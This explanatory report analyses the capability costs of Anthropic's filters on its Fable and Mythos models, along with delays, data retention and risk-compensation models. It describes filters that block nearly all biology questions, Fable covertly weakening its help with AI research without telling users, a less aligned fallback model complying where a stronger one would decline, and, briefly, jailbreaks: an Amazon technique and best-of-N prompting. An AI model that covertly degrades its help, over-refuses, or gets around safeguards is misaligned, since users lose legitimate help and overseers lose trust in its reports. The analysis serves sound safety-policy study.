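Anthropic defends the filters mainly by saying they rarely affect users. In its early data, less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8, and it describes Fable's performance in the other sessions as effectively the same as Mythos's. The company acknowledged that the filters were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests, but it preferred broad filters to a later release. It also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal.

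The benchmark results are compatible with a small average loss. If 5% of sessions fall back and the success rate in those sessions drops by 5 to 18 points, the average success rate falls by 0.3 to 0.9 points. That is a small loss in exchange for making a model with dangerous skills available to everyone. The average user also loses less than Terminal-Bench suggests because the safeguards intercept a smaller share of ordinary sessions than of benchmark tasks.

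Critics object that the losses fall on whole fields. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), describes the range of biology questions that Fable passes to Opus 4.8 as sometimes comically broad. The near-total refusal rate that Vals AI found and Anthropic's own description of the biology filter both support this. The critics and the company largely agree about what the filter does, but they disagree about whether to judge it by an average over all sessions, since a low average can hide near-total blocking in a small field.

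A session count also leaves out people who have stopped using Fable. A biologist who gets a fallback on every question may switch to another model, which lowers the reported rate without making Fable more useful to biologists.

### What a diverted specialist loses

How much someone in a filtered field loses depends on how much worse the fallback model is at their work. Anthropic's results for version 5.1 allow a rough estimate for biology, because flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and the results cover both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on the same life science tests. The last column below shows what a user would lose if the filter sent every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5 performed as well as it did in the tests. Negative numbers are gains.

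| Life science task | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Loss if diverted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis problems that human experts solved | 90.3 | 91.4 | −1.1 |
| Data analysis problems that human experts did not solve | 44.1 | 51.8 | −7.7 |
| Gene activity across a slice of tissue | 77.6 | 72.5 | 5.1 |
| Gene activity in single cells | 61.9 | 60.6 | 1.3 |
| Effects of mutations on proteins | 49.3 | 47.7 | 1.6 |
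| Designing new proteins | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.6 |
| Ranking protein designs for laboratory tests | 49.3 | 48.0 | 1.3 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2 | 61.1 | 9.1 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 77.2 | 80.0 | −2.8 |

The average loss is 1.4 points, and the fallback model, Opus 5, did better on three of the ten tests. A biologist whose questions all go to Opus 5 may therefore lose little on average, but someone who relies on the model to correct laboratory protocols would lose much more. The loss was probably larger at launch, when biology requests went to Opus 4.8. On the data analysis problems that experts had not solved, Mythos 5 scored 46.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 40.

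These estimates assume that the fallback model answers. Opus models have their own safeguards, and Opus 5.5 refused to help the researcher who asked about removing human DNA from patient samples. A specialist who gets no answer loses all of the model's help, not just the 1.4 points that separate it from the next model.

In cybersecurity, the gap between models can be much wider. Anthropic gave its models known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 passes such work to Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5, so a Fable user probably loses at least 45 percentage points. The filter is meant to stop attackers, so this loss is a capability cost only for people with a legitimate reason to write exploits, such as security professionals hired to test a company's defenses.

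Finding flaws is different from exploiting them. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write, though its filters still block searches in compiled programs. A programmer checking their own code therefore loses much less than a professional who has to show that an attack would work.

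The published results for version 5.2 omit Fable's scores in the fields where its users could lose the most capability. Anthropic's comparison table gives scores only for Mythos on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test. On the cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.2 led Opus 5.5 without safeguards by 8.7 and 8.3 points. Fable 5.2 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, so its users probably lose more than those margins whenever the filter intervenes.

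A company whose staff use Fable for a wide range of work can reasonably expect to lose less than one point. To estimate its own loss, a security firm needs the interception rate for its tasks and the fallback model's score on them. It could lose tens of points even if the average loss for all users were close to zero.

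## Costs that benchmarks miss: delay, staff, data and access

A benchmark compares existing models that the tester can use. It doesn't measure the weeks of delay before a release, the work of building the safeguards, or the number of customers who can't get the model or won't accept its terms. Anthropic has described most of these for Fable and Mythos but has put numbers on few.

### Delay before and after the launch

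Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, came out in early April 2026, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that about 50 organizations had access at first and 150 by June. Anthropic said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. As an example of the danger, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes in a test to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

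| Period in 2026 | Length | Who had access | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April to June 9 | About 9 weeks | 50 to 150 partners, to Mythos Preview | Anthropic was still building safeguards |
| June 9 to June 12 | 3 days | Everyone, to Fable 5 | – |
| June 12 to July 1 | 19 days | Nobody, to Fable 5; some US organizations, to Mythos 5 after June 26 | Government order |

The nine weeks before the launch are counted as delay from Anthropic's own safety requirements, but this may overstate their effect. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and sold for less than half the price, so Anthropic might not have offered Mythos Preview to everyone even if it had been harmless.

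The 19-day suspension had a different cause. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including Anthropic employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

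The suspension probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the argument for intervening anyway. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly, so an easy way around Fable's safeguards could have exposed the public to the same danger. This is a good reason to stop and check the report, but a weaker reason for a 19-day suspension if the tests were as clear as Anthropic describes.

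The episode also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer using Fable in July had therefore gone almost three weeks without the model and then got back a slightly less useful version.

### Waiting for a better filter

Anthropic could have avoided many false alarms by launching later. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". The company has an interest in defending its choice, but the estimate is consistent with the release of the narrower filter on August 7, 59 days after the launch. The filter might have taken longer without the launch, because real traffic helps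 developers find false positives.

Waiting to launch Fable until the filter improved would have made little difference to most biologists, who would have used an Opus model in the meantime either way. Everyone else got Fable about two months earlier, apart from the suspension, so launching with a broad filter was better for users than waiting. A less cautious filter on June 9 would have been better still for legitimate users, but it would have carried a higher risk of misuse, which usage figures can't measure.

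### Converting points into weeks

Expressing a performance loss as time makes it comparable with a delay. The conversion is

weeks lost = points lost ÷ points gained per week.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable's score rose from 42.0 to 55.8 in the twelve weeks between versions 5 and 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. That is a gain of 13.8 points, or 1.15 per week (about 5 per month). The filters lowered version 5.1's score by 5.1 points, so the loss is

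5.1 ÷ 1.15 = 4.4 weeks.

In other words, the filters set Fable's users back by about a month of progress on this kind of work.

This estimate is rough because filters also lowered the older score, so part of the rise between the two filtered scores can come from a change in the filters rather than a better model. Without the filters, Mythos rose from 45 to 60.9 over the same period, or about 1.3 points per week. At that pace, the 5.1-point loss equals 3.8 weeks of progress. The correction is small here, but it would be large if a developer had greatly relaxed its filters between versions. The margin of error on the 5.1 points matters more, since it means the answer ranges from about a day to nearly nine weeks.

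The result also depends on how fast scores are rising on the chosen test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable's score rose from 24.7 to 52.6 in the same twelve weeks, or 2.3 points per week. At that pace, the 0.7-point loss that Anthropic reported on this test for version 5.2 equals about two days of progress.

This conversion helps in deciding whether to release a model with an imperfect filter or wait for a better one. If a filter sets users back 4.4 weeks and a more precise one would take two months to build, the average user is better off with the imperfect filter now. But progress comes in separate releases, so a user can't always make up for a lost month by waiting a month. The conversion also fails for someone whose requests the filter always diverts. A better Fable doesn't help a security professional whose work still goes to Opus 4.8, so that person's delay lasts until Anthropic changes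 the filter, upgrades the fallback or grants access to Mythos.

### Staff and compliance

Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, but that figure is now mainly of historical interest. Much of the work on InstructGPT made the model easier to sell, while preventing harm is almost the only justification for the cost of a filter against cyberattacks. No comparable estimate seems to be public for a recent model, or for the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act or California's law on frontier models.

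In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, but it doesn't say how many there were. Since these people were already on the payroll, even a full account of the company's spending would miss most of what Anthropic gave up, which is the work they would otherwise have done. If the team grew from 50 people to 100, for example, other projects lost 50 person-months of work for each month the transfers lasted.

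After the suspension, Anthropic promised to add a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These costs are ongoing, unlike those of the rush before the launch. They also depend little on how many customers a developer has, so similar duties would take a larger share of a small company's budget.

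Some legal requirements add development costs but have almost no effect on performance. In July 2026, Anthropic and 190 other signatories joined a code of practice under the EU's AI Act on labeling AI-generated content. To comply, Anthropic had to add a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that lets software estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text. It also had to build a tool to detect the pattern. Anthropic reports that the watermark has no practical effect on the quality of Claude's answers, so a benchmark would miss the work of building both parts and keeping the detection service running.

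Customers can't see these costs in the price. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both sold for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so Anthropic did not charge extra for the version with more safeguards. Outsiders can't take a model apart the way NHTSA takes apart a car, so they would need the developer's records of who worked on what to estimate the costs.

### The 30-day data rule

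Some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. To detect such patterns, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for Mythos-class models for 30 days when Fable 5 launched. The rule made no difference to consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). But it overrode *zero data retention* agreements, under which Anthropic does not store an organization's prompts and answers. Forrester notes that customers could not opt out.

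By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read those that automated systems flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to the newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The article adds that hackers or courts could obtain any stored data. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, but OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never held their data.

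Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. Microsoft reportedly kept the model from its own employees while its lawyers reviewed the terms, even though it offered Fable to GitHub Copilot and Foundry customers. Warren writes in *Microsoft restricts internal use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* that employees could still use other Claude models, which had zero data retention. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests for the same reason, so the rule also reduced what outsiders could learn about the model.

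A company that turns Fable down loses all of Fable's advantage over the next-best model, including on work that no filter would have affected. That advantage did not last long, because by August Anthropic also had Opus 5, which the retention rule does not appear to have covered. Opus 5 beat the filtered Fable 5 by about 10 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and came within about a point of it on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields. For many companies, the rule therefore reduced available capability most in the first weeks after Fable's launch.

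Anthropic relaxed the rule when it released version 5.1, which had regained the lead over Opus 5. Eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention until Anthropic finished a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, the customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans it for misuse, and the customer's staff review anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design it, because many companies in regulated industries had found the original rule hard to accept. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers can now store their own prompts and answers. Thirty-day retention is still the default for everyone else.

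The new system replaces a loss of privacy with a smaller burden of expense and work. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers have to pay their cloud provider for storage and pay the reviewers. OpenAI is testing a rival system that would send the company only a narrow warning signal without exposing the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If either system detects misuse as well as the original rule did, most of the loss of privacy in June came from launching before the technology was ready. In August, however, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found that neither company had explained how its software could scan data that the company says it can't see.

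### Verified access and who is left out

Verification programs make filters less of an obstacle for professionals by checking the user instead of blocking the question. Anthropic has two such programs: security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which now offers advanced hacking skills on Mythos 5.2 and several other models, and the Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field a version of Mythos with looser biology filters. OpenAI also gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills.

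These programs started slowly. At Fable's launch in June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access to Mythos 5 "in the coming weeks", but it reported its first participants only around the release of version 5.1, about twelve weeks later. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but those in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus models for their professional work. Biologists therefore waited months longer than the general public for a model that could help with their research. Anthropic has since expanded both programs.

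Access also depended on nationality. When version 5.1 came out, only selected US organizations could use Mythos, so a hospital laboratory in Germany with the same qualifications as one in Boston had to use the filtered model. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier Claude models before release, did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute therefore could not test the model while Anthropic could still change the safeguards, so restricting access can also make a model less safe.

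If a share v of the legitimate users in a field have verified access, the average loss in that field is

(1 − v) × the loss of an unverified user.

Version 5.1 lost at least about 45 points on writing exploits. If half of the professionals who need this skill had access to Mythos, the average loss would fall to about 22 points, but the other half would still lose all 45. Independent researchers and small firms would probably be more common in the half without access, because they have fewer credentials to show and less time to apply.

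## Offsetting behavior by the users and makers of AI

Users and developers of AI might respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, as drivers might. Users may check a system's answers less carefully if they believe it is safe, and developers may release models they would otherwise have kept back. If a filter blocks a user's request, the user may switch to a model without one. A safeguard can also do some harm even if nobody changes their behavior, because a blocked request may go to a fallback model that handles it less safely.

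| What could reduce the benefit | Has anyone measured its size? |
|---|---|
| Users check less | In part. Experiments measure how far people rely on AI, but not how a misuse filter changes this |
| Developers release stronger models | No. There are formal models and one well-documented case |
| Blocked users switch to unguarded models | No |
| The fallback model behaves less safely | Yes, by Anthropic, which found a small effect |

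### Users who check less

The number of errors that get past a user depends on the system's error rate, e, and the share of errors the user catches, c:

errors that get through = e × (1 − c).

Suppose a safeguard cuts an AI system's error rate from 10% to 5%, and a user who used to catch 60% of the errors now catches only 20%. Errors still get through 4% of the time (10% × 0.4 before, 5% × 0.8 after), so the user has canceled the whole benefit. It is sensible to check a better system somewhat less, since checking takes time and finds fewer errors, but users may cut back too far if they overestimate how much the system has improved.

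*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which overconfidence in a drafter led to less checking and let more errors through. The drafter's true error rate was 30%. When the instructions for reviewing its briefs gave that rate, all 40 reviews included a lookup, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. The difference came entirely from the effort put into checking. Across all versions of the experiment, the error was fixed in all 20 reviews where a lookup revealed it, and the 16 errors that got through came from reviews without such a lookup.

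This is good evidence that believing an AI system is safe can lead people to check it less. It doesn't show how much of a safeguard's benefit this would offset, because the experiment changed only the belief, while a real safeguard would also reduce errors.

Tools for checking AI answers have mixed effects. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Some had only a PDF to check against, while others had one of two automated tools that supplied supporting information. Both tools made checking faster, by 0.62 and 0.98 standard deviations. The group whose tool used a language model also accepted more answers and trusted the AI more. Such tools are meant to speed up checking, and accepting more answers does harm only if the extra ones are wrong.

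*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested something closer to an everyday safety feature, a browser extension that warns people about risks in a chatbot's responses as they appear. The researchers suspect that users felt less need to check responses themselves while the extension was running. Afterward, when they used chatbots without it, 26 participants reported checking more than before the study, 17 about the same and two less. The warnings may have taught people what to look for, much as fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen. But these are self-reports, which can be badly wrong. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study in which software developers were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had sped up their work.

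Requiring people to confirm an AI system's work does not guarantee that they stay wary of it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a scientific literature review tool with mandatory checkpoints, but 22 of 63 participants still rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5 on a scale where 3 was roughly neutral. The study had no group without checkpoints, so it can't show whether the checkpoints raised or lowered trust.

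Safety measures may be less likely to make professionals careless. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed code reviewers and found that 52.6% said they would rely on a human author's reasoning when checking complicated logic, but only 15.0% said they would trust AI-written code because it passed its tests. The two options are not quite equivalent, and reviewers may act differently when tired than they report. Still, the answers don't suggest that passing an automated check makes most reviewers careless.

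#### AI agents that trust a guardrail

The closest parallel to Peltzman's driver is an AI agent that relies on a guardrail. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied agents with a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In one recorded run, the agent received a prediction of zero risk and went ahead without further checks. Some models had anticipated risks without the guardrail, but with it they used the predictions to confirm actions they had already prepared. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

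The same study found that a guardrail can score well on safety even without useful predictions. When the researchers replaced the guardrail's predictions with irrelevant text, one agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90.1 but task completion was only 13.7. An agent that does very little is usually safe, so part of a guardrail's apparent benefit may come from reducing how much the agent gets done.

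#### How large the effect is likely to be

None of these experiments compares how carefully people check a chatbot that has a misuse filter with how carefully they check one that doesn't. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of the research, notes that direct studies of how consumers check and rely on company chatbots in real settings "remain rare".

A filter like Fable's probably has little effect on how careful users are. Blocking requests about weapons doesn't make an answer about taxes more accurate, and most users never notice the filter, so they have little reason to relax. A label that marks an answer as "verified", or a guardrail that marks an action as safe, is more likely to make people careless. The review also finds that cited sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

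Before a company stops checking some kind of work, *Counting the Bandages* recommends roughly 3 ÷ q audits that find no errors, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. For a limit of 1%, that means 300 audits. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 audits would be about 5% (0.99^300).

### Developers who take more risk

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* begins with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align AI systems and every company learns how to use it, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

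Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe model competition between AI developers. In their model, each developer chooses a level of safety and gets the best performance available at that level. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but developers can then choose a riskier and more capable system to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole gain in safety. If a developer is already at the limit of what it can build, it can't readily increase performance further, so added safety reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are already reckless.

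#### When safer technology raises total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how a safety improvement can leave everyone worse off. In its model, two rival states race to deploy a technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that the paper calls *enmity*. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without risk.

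Total risk rises when a safety improvement is

- large enough to make the rivals switch to the powerful version, but
- too small to make that version as safe, over the whole race, as the cautious one.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, enmity is 0.3. The cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and ends the race, one way or the other, half the time. The powerful version ends it 95% of the time. Each state has a 25% chance per round of moving up a level of knowledge, and a state one level below the top reaches mastery when it moves up. Two states at that level choose the powerful version unless its chance of disaster is above about 20%, in which case they choose the cautious one.

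Suppose safety research lowers the powerful version's risk from 22% to 19%. Before the improvement, both states are cautious. One acts first, and half the time the other also gets a turn, so the chance of disaster in a round is

0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

The race continues only if neither turn ends it and neither state masters the technology, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.14. The risk over the whole race is therefore

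0.075 ÷ (1 − 0.14) = 8.7%.

After the improvement, both states deploy the powerful version, and the race nearly always ends in the first round. The total risk of disaster is about 20%, more than twice what it was before the technology became safer. The total risk returns to its original level only when the powerful version's own risk falls to about 8%.

Bitter rivals, however, deploy the powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so a safety improvement has less caution to undo. Such improvements are therefore more likely to help in a hostile race than in a friendly one, although reducing the hostility never raises the risk in this model.

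A partial offset seems more plausible than the perverse case, in which the offset exceeds 100%. Modeling Cooperation, describing the related model by Trager and colleagues, calls the perverse case "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In that model, it occurs only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, states choose among only a few levels of capability, so a small change in safety can cause a large jump in behavior. Real developers can adjust in smaller steps and would probably respond more gradually.

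#### Cheaper computing

A related result concerns the price of computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer divide its computing between performance, p, and safety, s, where s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. With X for the computing spent on each,

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

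Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s, the odds of safety, by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, that factor is 0.84, and a developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster would then have an 11.7% chance. If θ were 0.5, the chance would instead fall from 10% to 8.5%.

This condition is about computing getting cheaper for every purpose, not about safety alone getting cheaper. It does show that researchers would need to measure how fast the difficulty of safety grows with performance. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety scales with computing than on how performance does.

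#### Evidence on racing

In other models, danger can also restrain a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that two firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general system and another that adapts it for a specific use. In this model, weak rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe, while stronger and better-placed rules can improve both safety and performance.

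*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race in which the unsafe option was faster. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This behavior supports the assumption that competition drives risk-taking. The experiment didn't test how players respond when the technology becomes safer, so it is still unknown how much of a safeguard's benefit developers offset.

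### Safeguards as a condition of release

Claude Fable is a case of a developer releasing a stronger model because it had safeguards. Anthropic says it offers the model in two forms because of its powerful capabilities, and *Behold Mythos!* notes that Mythos 5 was not designed to be safe for general use. Without the filters, the public would probably have had to use Claude Opus 4.8 for longer.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5 but 1.6 points above Opus 4.8, so the capability cost becomes a gain when Opus 4.8 is the baseline. The filters made the model worse, but they also gave the public a better model than it would otherwise have had, much as better brakes let a car go faster. The 3.7-point gap is more useful to a company deciding how to build its filters, since a more precise filter could recover those points. The 1.6-point gain is more relevant to judging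 whether filters hold back the technology people use.

The release also affects misuse. Let the harm from an average malicious request be 1 with Opus 4.8 and k with the unfiltered stronger model. If the filter catches a share b of these requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, the average harm is

b × 1 + (1 − b) × k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 10 and b is 95%. The average harm is then 1.45, far below the 10 of an unfiltered release but 45% above the harm if Anthropic had released nothing. As long as blocked requests go to a model that was already available, filtering can limit the increase in misuse but can't reduce misuse below its earlier level.

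Whether this is offsetting behavior depends on what Anthropic would have done without the filter. If it would have released the model anyway, the filter prevents 95% of the added harm. If it would have kept the model private, the filter makes some added harm possible, along with all the benefits to legitimate users. The company's explanation fits the second case better. Neither k nor b seems to be public for real attackers, so the size of the increase is unknown. A full account would also subtract the attacks that defenders prevent with the stronger model.

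### Users who move to unguarded models

A filter prevents less harm if the people it blocks can get help elsewhere. If a share d of blocked attackers switch to another model, and that model is a fraction m as useful to them, switching offsets d × m of the filter's benefit. For example, if 80% switch to a model that is half as useful, the offset is 40%. For an easy task, where many models are equally useful, m is close to 1 and a filter on the strongest model prevents little harm.

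Attackers do use unguarded models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on November 24, 2026. The NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It attributed the lower costs of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An *open model* is one that anyone can download, so users can run it without the developer's filters.

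The warning is weak evidence of displacement, however, because the NCSC did not estimate how many of these attackers had first tried a guarded model or would have used a less strict one. Many may have chosen open models because they were cheap. The illegal resellers are a different problem, because they may be selling access to the guarded models themselves.

The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no capability a typical attacker would lack. This suggests that m is high for common attacks, so filtering the strongest models would not have prevented many of them. The finding does not show whether filters prevent the rarer attacks that only the strongest models can carry out, which Anthropic built Fable's filters to stop.

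No published study seems to have measured displacement. Measuring it is hard because nobody keeps central records of what people ask a model on their own computers. Researchers could check whether attacks using other models changed soon after a developer tightened or loosened a filter, but they would still have to separate the filter's effect from the effect of improvements in the open models.

Safeguards can also encourage people to build alternatives. At launch, Fable 5 weakened its help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected that researchers could no longer trust the model in their field, and reported that the restrictions had strongly motivated the author's peers who build open models. Within days, Anthropic replaced the hidden measure with a filter and a fallback. One writer's report about colleagues doesn't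 show how much extra work on open models followed, but it suggests a long-term drawback that a count of blocked requests would miss.

### A less aligned model behind the filter

When a system passes blocked requests to another model, that model's behavior matters too. Anthropic tested this for Fable 5.1 by running its usual automated audit with the system's filters and fallback turned on. In about 720 investigations per model, another AI system put the model in difficult situations and scored its behavior. Switching to the fallback model caused "minor regressions on several dimensions", because that model was sometimes less aligned than the one it replaced. For example, it may comply with a request that the stronger model would have declined.

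The comparison system was Mythos 5.1 with its cybersecurity filters off and most other filters on. It was set to stop the conversation instead of handing it to a fallback, so the difference partly reflects that setting, not just the presence of a filter.

Much of the regression probably comes from Opus 4.8, the fallback for cybersecurity. Opus 5, the fallback for biology, did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the main audit. Opus 4.8 is older. When Fable first launched, Anthropic rated Opus 4.8 about as well aligned as Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 has since improved on Mythos 5.

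A small fall in alignment scores doesn't mean that the filters increase harm overall. The fallback model is also less capable, so its help is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic adds that when scores are this low, they mostly measure whether a model will give slight help, not how serious that help is. The audit is also designed to provoke bad behavior, so it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

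Blocking requests outright would remove the weak point, but legitimate users would lose far more capability than they do with a fallback, as Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond showed. Using Opus 5 as the fallback for cybersecurity as well would probably improve both alignment and usefulness, but it would also give more help to any attacker who got past Opus 5's own safeguards.

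## Whether the capability cost falls over time

Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic cut the extra computing that its filters need from 23.7% to about 1%. An optimist would expect other capability costs to fall in the same way, for three reasons:

1. Most of the cost comes from imprecision, which means that a safeguard affects harmless uses it was never meant to affect.
2. Engineers make safeguards more precise over time.
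3. The safety requirement stays the same while they do so.

If all three are true, the cost shrinks until only the part that precision can't remove is left. A simple formula shows why the requirement has to stay fixed. Let a be the share of harmless requests that fall in the area a filter guards, and f the share of those that it blocks. Then

share of all harmless requests blocked = a × f.

If a is 2% and f is 40%, the filter blocks 0.8% of harmless requests. Better engineering that halves f to 20% cuts the loss to 0.4%. But if the next model is more dangerous and the developer guards twice as large an area, the loss returns to 0.8% (4% × 20%).

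### Car equipment gets cheaper, but cars carry more of it

NHTSA estimates that the cost of safety equipment per car fell slightly from 1976 to 1985, while requirements hardly changed, and then rose again with new standards and devices.

Parts usually become cheaper as factories gain experience. Engineers describe this with a *learning curve*, in which each doubling of total production to date cuts the unit cost by the same percentage, r:

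unit cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^(number of doublings).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device costs $400 once factories have made a million of them, and that r is 7%. After 16 million units, or four doublings, it costs $400 × 0.93⁴ = $299. Four more doublings, to 256 million units, would lower the cost to $224, but at 16 million new vehicles a year they would take another 15 years. The cost therefore falls faster while the device is spreading through the market than after every car has it.

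This effect is hard to isolate for airbags, antilock brakes and stability control. NHTSA's 2019 figures ($365 for frontal airbags, and $505 for antilock brakes and stability control together) already include an adjustment for learning, so they are not independent evidence that costs fell. Frontal airbags also became more complex after NHTSA required them to be less dangerous to children and small adults, so a newer airbag could cost more than an old one even if the original design had become cheaper to make. Stability control was cheaper to add because it could use the wheel sensors and hydraulic parts that antilock brakes already needed.

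### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

If engineers routinely find cheaper ways to comply, regulation should cost less than regulators predict. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predictions with later studies of actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predicted total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

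Much of the overestimation came from misjudging how much the rules would achieve, not how much each unit of improvement would cost. Suppose a regulator expects factories to remove 100 tons of a pollutant at $1,000 per ton, for a total of $100,000. If they remove only 70 tons at that price, the actual cost is $70,000. The prediction was $30,000 too high, but each ton still cost $1,000 to remove, and the public got 30% less benefit than expected.

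The evidence on unit costs is less encouraging. Harrington and colleagues found that for rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, predictions of unit cost were too high about as often as too low. Predictions were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, which reward companies for finding cheaper methods.

Predictions of total cost tend to be too high for several reasons:

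- Regulators base estimates on existing technology and can't foresee inventions.
- Some companies would have made the change without the rule, and others don't fully comply with it.
- Agencies sometimes relax a rule after estimating its cost, or deliberately estimate the maximum cost.
- Companies have a reason to complain about an estimate that is too low, but little reason to correct one that is too high.

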